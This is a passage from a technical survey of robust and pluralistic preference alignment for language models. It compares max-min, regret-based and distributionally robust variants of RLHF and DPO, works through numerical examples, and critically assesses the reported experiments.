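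On the first pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from each group correctly predicted 67% of one group's test choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many users as the second, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than chance. Expectation-maximisation, with the number of groups set to two, had assigned every user to the correct group by the fourth round.

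Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original Tulu2-7B's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Judged by the wish for | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Expert answers | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
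| Concise answers | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Thorough answers | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly answers | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The gap of 10 to 15 points between the first and last columns for the minority groups includes the benefit of balanced data, because the paper describes fitting the max-min reward models to evenly divided users. Against a single reward trained on equal groups, the max-min policy gained 8 points on expert answers and 1 to 3 points everywhere else. With 50 prompts and one verdict on each, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points. Most of the improvement over the ten-to-one policy could therefore come from balancing the data.

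One policy beat the original model by both standards in every pair, which is also odd because the standards are opposites. Training may have improved the answers in ways that GPT-4 rewarded regardless of the group's wishes, in which case the win rates partly measure general quality.

### Mixing policies to equalise regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, adapted the same idea to DPO. Their algorithm infers hidden groups without fitting reward models, and gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. It trains a separate DPO policy for each group. If an annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1, their comparisons have weight 0.9 in training the first policy and 0.1 in training the second. The estimated size of a group is its average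 membership probability across annotators.

The second stage combines the finished policies. The combined policy picks group k's policy with probability w_k to generate the answer, where the weights w₁, …, w_K add up to one. The weights are chosen to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own policy minus the average reward it gets from the mixture. DPO expresses rewards through log-probabilities, so the algorithm can compute these regrets by sampling from each policy and scoring the samples with the others. It can then find the weights by solving a small zero-sum game over a table of numbers, without training the language model further.

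The only test was a simulation with three possible responses and 200 annotators, who each made ten comparisons. Three groups with different favourite responses made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the annotators, and the algorithm recovered these shares. Ordinary DPO learned to give the largest group's favourite, while the mixture had weights close to a third each and gave all three groups equal regret.

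Treating annotators equally lowered the average satisfaction rate from 53.5% to about 33%. Ordinary DPO gave 53.5% of annotators the response they wanted every time, while the mixture gave everyone the response they wanted about a third of the time. No policy could have avoided this trade-off, because no response in the simulation was acceptable to more than one group.

### Comparing rewards between groups

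Preference data determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant, so choosing the lowest reward requires a convention for comparing groups. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm compares the groups' average learned rewards directly. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one group's reward is below another's for every response, the policy will depend mostly on the lower one.

A simple correction is to shift each group's rewards so that its least-liked response scores zero. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this is not enough. Suppose one user gives three responses rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another gives them 0, 10 and 1. The lowest reward is 0.01 for the second response and 0.02 for the third, so max-min picks the third. Compared with the second response, this gives the first user 0.01 more and the second user 9 less. Minimising the worst regret picks the second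 response, because its largest regret is 0.01, compared with 9 for the third.

*MPO* instead subtracts β log Z(x) from each group's reward, where Z(x) is the normalising constant from the derivation of DPO. The subtracted term is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could achieve for the group on that prompt, so the max-min objective becomes a min-max regret objective, with the KL penalty included in the regret. Agarwal and Zhang made the same correction to losses by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss.

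Using regret removes the arbitrary constant from each group's reward function but leaves the scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, a group's reward differences are large if its members choose consistently, whether or not they care much about the result. A careless group that clicks at random gets a flat reward function. Every policy then gives it the same average reward, so its regret is zero and it has no influence on the method of Chidambaram and colleagues. In group-robust DPO, by contrast, such a group can receive all the weight. A group of sincere people who are evenly divided also gets a flat reward function, so it too has no influence when regret is used.

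### Cost and the number of groups

MaxMin-RLHF has to train one reward model per group and evaluate the policy with all of them during reinforcement learning. *MPO* avoids the reinforcement learning stage if a policy for each group already exists. It proves that the best max-min policy, with its corrected rewards, has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · … · π_K(y | x)^λ_K,

where π_k is the policy trained for group k alone and the weights λ add up to one. Only the K weights remain to be found. The paper reports results on a seven-billion-parameter model that match or exceed those of MaxMin-RLHF at a much lower cost, although someone still has to train the K policies.

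This product behaves differently from the mixture used by Chidambaram and colleagues. Suppose one group's policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20, and another's gives them 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. An equal mixture gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so it usually produces one group's favourite, which the other group's policy would almost never produce. The product with equal weights gives about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53, so it favours C, which neither group likes best but both find acceptable.

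In all three methods, the developer chooses the number of groups. Two of the methods infer the groups, and their tests used the correct number because the experimenters had created the groups. With real annotators, the number of types is unknown. As with recorded groups, large groups hide disagreement and small ones have little data. If there are too many groups, a few eccentric or careless annotators can also form their own group, and the policy must then raise that group's reward. Developers cannot choose the number by fit to the training data, because adding groups allows a closer fit. Predicting held-out choices by the same annotators is a better test, but it requires enough labels from each person.

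### Any reward near the learned one

Using a finite set of fitted reward functions assumes that one of them is right for each group, but the learned reward may be inaccurate. As training raises the learned reward, the true quality of the responses often rises at first and then falls, because the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) guards against this by allowing the true reward to be any function near the learned one.

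The ambiguity set contains distributions over reward functions, which could describe a population of users with different tastes. For each prompt, a distribution must lie within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward. The algorithm measures distance by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards of all possible responses. With δ = 2, for example, one response's reward could change by 2, or two responses' rewards by 1 each.

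The set offers no protection when users disagree. Expected reward averages over prompts, responses and users, and the order of these averages makes no difference. Averaging over users first replaces the distribution with its mean reward function. If half of users give a response a reward of 1 and the other half give it −1, its expected reward is 0, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also prove that the mean reward functions available within distance δ are exactly the reward functions within distance δ of the learned one, so the problem is the same as one with a single, uncertain reward function.

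This result depends on the target being an average. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use a target that also penalises spread,

−(1/a) · log E[exp(−a · R)],

where R is the satisfaction of a randomly drawn user and a > 0 sets the aversion to risk. At a = 1, the response that everyone is indifferent to still has a value of 0, but the one that divides users between 1 and −1 has a value of −0.43. The formula equals a worst case over reweighted populations of users, with a penalty for the KL divergence from the original population. Zou and colleagues apply it when choosing among candidate responses to a prompt, without retraining the model. Max-min over groups also falls outside the mean-reward result, because it takes a minimum over groups before any averaging between them.

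### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Standard DRO chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, meaning its expected reward under the least favourable reward function in the set. Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimise the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's expected reward and that of the best policy for the same reward function, so lowering the reward of every response by the same amount does not change it.

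An example with two responses, A and B, shows the difference. Suppose A has a learned reward of 1 and B has one of 0, the budget δ is 2, and the policy chooses A with probability p.

For worst-case value, the most damaging change spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the more probable response. The policy's expected reward then falls from p to

p − 2 · max(p, 1 − p).

This equals 3p − 2 when p is below 1/2 and −p when p is above 1/2, so it rises until p = 1/2 and then falls. The best policy therefore gives A and B equal probability, regardless of the learned preference for A.

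For worst-case regret, only the difference between the two rewards matters. The learned difference is 1 and the budget can change it by up to 2 in either direction, so it lies between −1 and 3. If A is better by 3, always choosing A would have been best, and the policy loses 3 each time it chooses B. Its regret is 3(1 − p). If B is better by 1, the regret is p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

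3(1 − p) = p, so p = 3/4.

The policy chooses A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.75. Choosing them equally often would give a worst-case regret of 1.5.

The budget δ also affects the two criteria differently. Below δ = 1, both give A a probability of 1, because no permitted change can make B better. Above 1, the value criterion immediately switches to equal probabilities for A and B, whatever the size of δ. The regret criterion gives A a probability of 1/2 + 1/(2δ), which falls gradually to 0.625 at δ = 4 and 0.55 at δ = 10.

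With more responses, the regret solution first spreads probability among those with rewards close to the best. If the learned rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 and the budget is 0.5, it gives the responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while standard DRO gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In general, every response other than the best gets a probability proportional to the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and the best response gets the rest. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses get some probability.

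Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret solution has at least as high a true expected reward as the value solution whenever the learned reward ranks the responses correctly. In that case, however, always choosing the top response is better still, and neither kind of hedging is needed. If the ranking is wrong, the regret solution can do worse than the value solution. In the two-response example with B truly better by 1, the regret policy loses 0.75 on average and the value policy loses 0.5. Regret is the less cautious criterion because it relies more on the learned ranking, so its performance depends on the ranking's quality.

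### Testing the regret method

A language model has too many possible responses for these solutions to be computed directly. Training uses group relative policy optimisation, which samples several responses to a prompt and judges each one relative to the others. The regret method changes only the rewards. In its exact form, it adds a bonus of δ to the response with the largest value of learned reward minus δ times probability. This is a response that the reward model rates highly but the policy seldom produces. Because that response may not be in the sample, the best-performing version spreads the bonus over the sampled responses. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from its starting point.

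The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from a public dataset of conversations. A small reward model supplied the training signal, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of test pairs. The team ran each method for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty, and recorded the highest gold reward the method reached on held-out prompts. The rewards in the table are improvements over the initial policy.

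| Method | Peak gold reward | Training reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret method, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| Group relative policy optimisation | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret method, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The best regret variant improved on ordinary training by 0.16, but the simpler variant did worse than both ordinary methods. The gain therefore depended on how the algorithm assigned the bonus and set the budget, not just on replacing value with regret. It also depended on errors in the reward model. The methods performed much more alike with a more accurate reward model, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs.

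The design favoured the regret method in some respects. The gold model had labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the training reward model, and it guided the choice of settings. The paper describes a search over settings for the regret method but not for standard DRO, which ran with a fixed budget. PPO and group relative policy optimisation ran without a KL penalty, a common safeguard against exploiting the reward model. Reaching peak reward depends on knowing when to stop training, which in practice would require developers to have their own gold model. Because the gold model is not a person, the results provide little evidence about whether people would prefer the responses.

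Wang, Liu and Blanchet attribute the poor result of standard DRO to excessive pessimism. The two-response example shows how this can happen, since a large enough budget makes the value criterion discard a useful ranking. But the experiment does not clearly show the same mechanism. An overly cautious policy should gain little training reward, whereas standard DRO gained slightly more than the best regret variant and moved about as far from the initial model. Its responses scored well under the training reward model but not under the gold model. The result is good evidence that guarding against the worst-case value can be worse than no robustness at all, but weaker evidence that caution was the reason.

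## Reweighting comparisons when groups are unknown

Without a record of who gave each label, a developer cannot weight groups of annotators but can still weight individual comparisons. The ambiguity set is then a ball containing every distribution within some radius of the training data.

### From a radius to weights

Suppose a batch contains four comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.25, so the average loss is 0.55. Robust training uses the weights that make the weighted average loss as high as the radius allows.

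With total variation, a radius of 0.25 allows a quarter of the total weight to move. The most damaging move takes all the weight from the easiest comparison and adds it to the hardest. The weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the objective rises to 0.90. At a radius of 0.5 it is 1.23, and from 0.75 upwards only the hardest comparison counts. In general, the robust loss at radius ρ is

ρ · (largest loss) + (1 − ρ) · (average loss of the hardest 1 − ρ of the comparisons).

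A single comparison can therefore have a lot of influence. In a batch of 16, a radius of 0.2 gives the hardest comparison 4.2 times its ordinary weight and gives the three easiest no weight.

A limit on KL divergence gives smoother weights. Maximising the weighted loss under this limit makes each weight proportional to exp(loss / temperature). At a temperature of 1, the four weights are about 0.13, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.54, and the objective is 0.92. Every comparison keeps some weight, but at a temperature of 0.1 the hardest one gets more than 99.99% of the total.

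The KL radius that corresponds to a given temperature depends on the losses. In this batch, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a radius of 0.19, but if training halves all four losses, the radius falls to 0.05. With a fixed temperature, the ambiguity set therefore shrinks as the model fits the data better.

The logistic loss already emphasises hard comparisons, and reweighting increases that emphasis. If we measure each comparison's influence on the model by the slope of its loss, the hardest of the four has 56% of the total influence in ordinary training. The total-variation weights raise its share to 75%, and the exponential weights raise it to 81%.

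The ball also covers changes in the sizes of unrecorded groups. A total-variation radius of 0.2 covers any change in which a group's share of the comparisons rises by up to 20 percentage points, if the comparisons within each group stay the same. For example, a minority could grow from 20% to 40%. Covering a population made up entirely of that minority could require a radius of 0.8.

However, the hardest comparisons need not come from a particular group of people. They may involve unusual prompts, responses of similar quality or misclicks, and the weighting does not distinguish between these cases. Dr. DPO, another robust version of DPO, is designed to handle wrong labels and instead gives high-loss comparisons less weight.

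### Robust reward models, PPO and DPO

Mandal and colleagues reweight each batch in this way for the reward model, the policy and DPO, mainly using total variation. They hold the weights fixed during each training step. The weights apply to comparisons for the reward model and DPO, and to prompts for policy training. The policy generates a response to each prompt in the batch, and the algorithm gives more weight to prompts with a low reward after the KL penalty. The theoretical version uses natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. The experiments use PPO and multiply the weights by its estimates of how good each response was.

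A reward model could score every answer to one prompt 5 points lower and still fit the data equally well. Robust policy training that weights prompts by reward would then concentrate on that prompt for no good reason. Weighting comparisons by loss avoids this problem because the lower scores don't change the loss.

The team proves that the algorithms converge under simplifying assumptions, which require the reward to be a linear function of fixed features or the policy to be log-linear. The robust loss is then convex for reward estimation and DPO. It comes within about ε of its minimum after on the order of 1/ε² steps, each using roughly 1/ε² comparisons, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons. Policy training needs only about log(1/ε) steps, but roughly 1/ε⁴ samples in each. For neural reward models, the team expects convergence only to a point where the gradient is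 zero, which may not be the best solution.

Two of these results have problems even in the linear case. The batch size that the theorem requires for reward estimation does not depend on how rare the hardest comparisons are. Suppose one comparison in a million contradicts all the others. At a radius of 0.25, the worst distribution gives it a weight of just over a quarter, but almost no batch contains it, so the algorithm almost never uses it. The theorem therefore cannot hold in general, and the algorithm is less pessimistic than the objective it is supposed to solve. Being less pessimistic may be an advantage if the rare comparison is a mistake.

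The theorem on policy training assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps some minimum weight. Under total variation, this assumption fails once the radius reaches 1/n for a batch of n prompts, because the worst-case weighting then gives at least one prompt no weight, as in the four-comparison batch.

### Accuracy at different radii

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. The table shows these percentages for models based on Gemma-2B, with standard errors from five runs.

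| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| Radius 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| Radius 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| Radius 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
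| Radius 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The robust model's best average is 0.6 points above the standard model's, or about one standard error of the difference. The paper emphasises the improvement in reasoning, which is 4.6 points at a radius of 0.2, or just under two standard errors. The best-established difference between the two models is the robust model's loss of 2.5 points on Chat-Hard, which includes pairs designed to mislead. That loss is about three and a half standard errors.

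The paper reports scores on the reasoning sub-tasks only for single runs. In the run at a radius of 0.2, most of the gain came from one set of maths solutions, where accuracy rose from 47.7%, slightly below chance, to 61.7%. Average accuracy across six programming languages rose by only about one point. The largest reported gain, 23.4 points on the same maths set, came from a run at a radius of 0.4. That run averaged 74.6 on the whole benchmark, but the five runs at this radius averaged 61.0. Training at this radius evidently succeeds in some runs and fails badly in others.

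Other results also suggest that 0.6 points is within the noise. After removing one source of training data, the team reported two standard models whose averages also differed by 0.6 points (73.6 and 73.0). With the larger Mistral-7B as the base model, standard training scored higher than the best robust model, 79.3 to 78.8.

Robust PPO had similarly small effects on Gemma-2B. The team tested it on HHH, which measures helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. At a radius of 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH and from 59.9% to 61.6% (standard error 1.0) on MT-Bench. At other radii, accuracy stayed within about a point of standard PPO's. On Mistral-7B the gains from robust PPO were much larger, but something had evidently gone wrong with the baseline, because standard PPO scored between 31% and 42% on the test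 sets, well below chance.

The evidence for robust DPO is better.

| Training | HHH, Gemma-2B | MT-Bench, Gemma-2B | HHH, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Radius 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| Radius 0.4 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Radius 0.8 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
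| Radius 1.0 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Most radii improved both the MT-Bench and HHH scores on Mistral-7B, although the paper gives no standard errors for that model. On Gemma-2B, MT-Bench improved at every radius, but HHH clearly improved only at a radius of 0.8.

Robustness to shift may not explain these gains. Robust DPO also raised accuracy on held-out data from Unified-Feedback, from 60.9% to 64.5% on Gemma-2B and from 69.5% to 72.2% on Mistral-7B. The Gemma-2B result used a radius of 1, where the worst case puts all the weight on the hardest comparison in each batch. Protecting against new prompts should somewhat reduce performance on familiar ones, so an improvement on both suggests that reweighting also made training more effective in some other way. The experiments do not identify how.

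These accuracies are also a limited measure of the quality of a chatbot's answers, because a policy can rank two existing responses correctly and still write a poor one. On RewardBench, the team counted a policy as correct on a pair if it gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, and the other policy scores appear to follow the same rule.

### The Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

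Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two other versions, WDPO and KLDPO. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball, which extends to comparisons outside the data. Searching over all of them is impractical. Instead, WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

average loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²).

Here ∇_z ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the comparison, not the model's parameters. Its length, the slope, is how fast the loss rises when the comparison changes slightly in the worst direction.

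The penalty follows from how a Wasserstein ball limits movement. In WDPO's version, the root-mean-square distance that the comparisons move can be at most ρ. Suppose two comparisons have slopes of 1 and 7, and ρ is 0.1. The most damaging choice moves each one in proportion to its slope, by 0.02 and 0.14. Their losses rise by about 0.02 and 0.98, so the average rises by 0.5. The formula gives the same answer, 0.1 × 5, because the root-mean-square slope is 5. This reasoning assumes that each slope stays constant over the distance moved, so it works only for a small radius.

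Words are discrete and cannot change slightly, so WDPO measures slopes with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Most small changes to an embedding do not correspond to any text. A related limitation of robust DPO, noted in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the distance that defines the ball may not match what people consider similar.

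The embeddings also leave out the label, which is either 0 or 1, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. The penalty therefore protects only against small changes to how the model represents the text. Xu and colleagues present the method as protection against changing preferences, and in the theory the ball does contain distributions in which different responses win. In practice, any protection against users who prefer the other response must come indirectly, from a policy that reacts less strongly to its training data.

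In distributed training, each processor handles only a few comparisons at a time, which makes the square root of their average squared slope noisy. The implementation therefore drops the root, so the penalty in the example becomes 2.5 instead of 0.5. The team justifies this as an upper bound, which is true only if the average squared slope is at least 1. The published radii for WDPO, 0.005 and 0.01, are thus penalty coefficients, not distances between distributions.

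KLDPO uses the exponential weights, with a temperature that the developer fixes in advance. It takes less compute than WDPO, which has to compute a second gradient. For the larger models, Xu and colleagues set β to 0.01 and used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1. The small β keeps the losses close together, so these temperatures are less extreme than they sound next to the four-comparison example. Even so, the lowest temperature gives very unequal weights. A comparison with a log-ratio difference of 10 has a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, against 0.693 for one with a margin of zero. At a temperature of 0.005, the comparison with zero margin gets about 17,000 times the weight of the other.

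### How much data robust DPO needs

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters that WDPO and KLDPO learn from n comparisons shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. If these rates are exact, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons with ordinary DPO and 16 times as many with the robust versions. The error is the distance from the parameters that the same method would learn from unlimited data, so the result does not show whether those parameters suit future users.

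The proof assumes a log-linear policy with bounded parameters. It also assumes that every distribution in the ball contains comparisons varied enough to determine all the parameters, which limits how large the ball can be. The rate is slower because the proof bounds the error in the loss first and derives the error in the parameters from it. The robust loss on n comparisons is within about n^(−1/2) of its true value. Because the loss curves upwards around its minimum, the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters is also at most about n^(−1/2), so the distance itself is at most about n^(−1/4). The faster proof for ordinary DPO works directly with the gradient, which is harder when the worst distribution changes with the parameters.

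Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, identify a gap in this argument, which bounds the error in the loss for parameter values chosen in advance but then applies the bound to values that depend on the data. They fill the gap in their own analysis by proving a bound that holds for all parameter values at once, and show that the error also grows with the number of parameters.

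They also prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for robust versions of REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match reward differences by least squares. In the introduction they extend this rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but in the conclusion they only conjecture it for DPO-based losses. The slower rate may therefore result more from the method of proof than from robustness itself.

### Experiments that change the preferences

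A method that copes with new prompts may not cope with new people, so it matters what an experiment changes between training and testing.

| Experiment | Prompts or tasks | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, all tests | New benchmarks | Change with the benchmark, without control |
| Xu and colleagues, emotions | Same kind | Different mix of two rewards |
| Xu and colleagues, response qualities | Same kind | Different qualities count |
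| Xu and colleagues, leaderboard | New tasks | None, since tasks have right answers |
| Sahu and Wells, human labels | New prompts | From a reward model to human annotators |

The tests by Mandal and colleagues suit their focus on new prompts, but the emotion experiment by Xu and colleagues isolates a change in preferences much better. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences from a reward that weighted a classifier's anger score at 0.1 and its fear score at 0.9. They then scored the model's text with other weights, up to a reward for anger alone. DPO did best when the test weights were close to the training weights, and its reward fell considerably as the weight on anger increased. WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable and did better than DPO under these shifts.

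Sahu and Wells repeated this experiment and described the gains of WDPO and KLDPO over DPO as modest. Their robust versions of REBEL did better, especially one that set its weights using chi-squared divergence, which penalises large changes in weight more than total variation does. Both papers report these results mainly as plots.

For the experiment on response qualities, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 qualities, such as honesty and coherence. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on equal blends of two qualities and tested it on five, at least some of which were not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five. One set-up blended correctness and helpfulness, which were both among the five tested. A model that improves on both also improves on their average, which is the preference it was trained on. As with robust DPO on Unified-Feedback,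 some of the gain therefore seems unrelated to shift.

The leaderboard experiment shows the largest numbers but provides no evidence about preferences, because it scores models on tasks such as solving maths problems and following precise instructions. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, KLDPO at a temperature of 0.005 scored 0.24 on maths, compared with 0.03 for DPO, and 0.72 on following instructions, compared with 0.62. It did worse on multi-step reasoning, scoring 0.34 against 0.44. After DPO, this model scored lower on maths than the one-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.07 or 0.08. The comparison does not include the models before preference training, so KLDPO may have preserved an ability that DPO damaged, rather than adding one.

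Sahu and Wells also trained models on ArmoRM's scores and tested them on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. They counted a win when training had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For the one-billion-parameter model, DPO won on 72.1% of pairs, WDPO on 73.5% and KLDPO on 74.1%. They report margins of about 1.6 points for each figure but don't explain how they calculated them. The eight-billion-parameter model showed similar gains. The test changed both the prompts and the source of the preferences, so it cannot separate their effects. Later studies of other robust methods include WDPO as a baseline.

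None of these experiments trains a model on preferences from one mix of real people and tests it on preferences from another. The best evidence for robustness to changing preferences comes from a small model and a blend of two emotion scores.

### Choosing a radius for an unknown shift

In the tests by Mandal and colleagues, the best radius was 0.2 for Gemma-2B reward models but between 0.4 and 1 for DPO, depending on the model and benchmark. The team could identify these values only from the test results, but a developer has to choose a radius before the shift happens.

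The usual theory sets the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. This guards against sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, so the radius shrinks too. The gradient penalty in WDPO, for example, relies on a result in which the radius is proportional to 1/√n. But collecting more comparisons from the old users does not make a change in users smaller. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that the confidence level can become meaningless if the distribution at the centre of the ball is wrong, and a future shift makes that distribution wrong by definition.

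*Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) states that, even for sampling error, theoretical radii tend to be too cautious and depend on unknown constants. It recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation instead. The developer divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one part with each candidate radius, and measures the loss on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the developer chooses the radius with the lowest average loss.

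Cross-validation does not solve shift, because the held-out comparisons come from the same people as the rest. If 70% of annotators prefer A in the training data, about 70% also prefer it in the held-out data. With plenty of data, the ordinary reward difference of 0.85 then has the lowest validation loss, so cross-validation selects a radius of zero. With little data it may select a larger radius, but only because robustness also reduces overfitting. Blanchet and colleagues show this connection for regression, where the radius is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients.

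A more relevant test would hold out a whole country, time period or data source, though the results could still be hard to interpret. When Mandal and colleagues removed HH-RLHF from the training data, the standard reward model scored 78.2% on HHH. Robust models scored 80.6% at a radius of 0.2, 76.9% at 0.4 and 80.6% at 0.8. These were single runs, and they give no clear reason to prefer one radius to another.

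The radius can also be chosen by a criterion other than lowest validation loss. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats the robust loss as an upper bound on the actual loss. In an experiment on purchasing decisions, it selects the radius by how often this bound holds on held-out batches, and tries larger radii if none reaches the target. For preference data, this would avoid automatically choosing a radius of zero, but the held-out batches would still have to resemble data from future users.

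*Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (2022) suggests that the radius can instead express the decision-maker's attitude to risk. With total variation, a radius of 0.2 puts a fifth of the objective's weight on the single largest loss and ignores the fifth of preference comparisons with the smallest losses. Few developers would choose this weighting deliberately, particularly if the largest loss might come from a wrong label.

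Part of the difficulty is that a single radius covers several kinds of change. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) argues that a ball over prompts, responses and labels together includes irrelevant cases, which can make training too cautious. *TPO* separates changes in groups, prompts and preferences.

If a developer can predict the size of a change, total variation at least gives the radius a concrete meaning. Suppose non-native speakers make up 10% of annotators, and the developer expects them to make up 25% of users. A radius of 0.15 covers this change if preferences within each group stay the same, but it also covers much worse changes. If the average loss is 0.9 for non-native speakers and 0.4 for everyone else, the expected change raises the overall loss from 0.45 to about 0.53. If the hardest comparison in the data has a loss of 5, however, the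 robust loss is at least 0.15 · 5 + 0.85 · 0.45 ≈ 1.13, more than twice the loss the developer expects. If the developer recorded which annotators are non-native speakers, they could train for the expected change alone.

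## Wrong labels and minority views call for opposite weights

A comparison that the model fits badly may be mislabelled, or it may sincerely express a view that is rare in the data. Standard DRO gives more weight to both kinds, so the model also learns more from mistakes, while methods built for label noise give less weight to both, so the model also learns less from minority views.

Researchers already interpret disagreement between a label and a reward model as either a wrong label or a minority view. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human labels, flipped every label that the model contradicted (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries), and treated the flipped labels as correct in all its experiments. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) compares a minority's labels with a global reward model and keeps only those that the model contradicts,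 because they may show a distinctive cultural preference.

Estimates of label noise are ambiguous in the same way. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that 20–40% of preference pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent", and *PORT* (2026) gives the same range for labelling errors alone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses software that flags suspicious labels, and puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. Annotators in *Diverging Preferences* disagreed about as often, mostly for reasons other than outright errors, so much of the estimated noise may be disagreement rather than error.

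### Dr. DPO favours the comparisons it already fits

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", and presents it as DRO with a KL ball around the training data. The method uses the distribution in the ball that maximises the average of log σ(m), where m is the margin. But log σ(m) is the negative of the DPO loss, so this distribution has the lowest average loss, not the highest as in standard DRO.

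In terms of the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n, Dr. DPO chooses the weights q₁, …, q_n that minimise

q₁ℓ₁ + … + q_nℓ_n + β′ · KL(q, equal weights).

The coefficient β′ sets the cost of departing from equal weights. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights adding up to one, makes each q_i proportional to exp(−ℓ_i / β′). Substituting these weights back gives the Dr. DPO loss:

−β′ · log[average of exp(−ℓ_i / β′)].

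Removing both minus signs gives the corresponding loss for standard DRO. For the batch with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 gives weights of about 0.35, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.09. This lowers the average loss from 0.55 under equal weights to 0.33. Standard DRO at a temperature of 1 raises the average instead, because it gives the hardest comparison more than half the weight.

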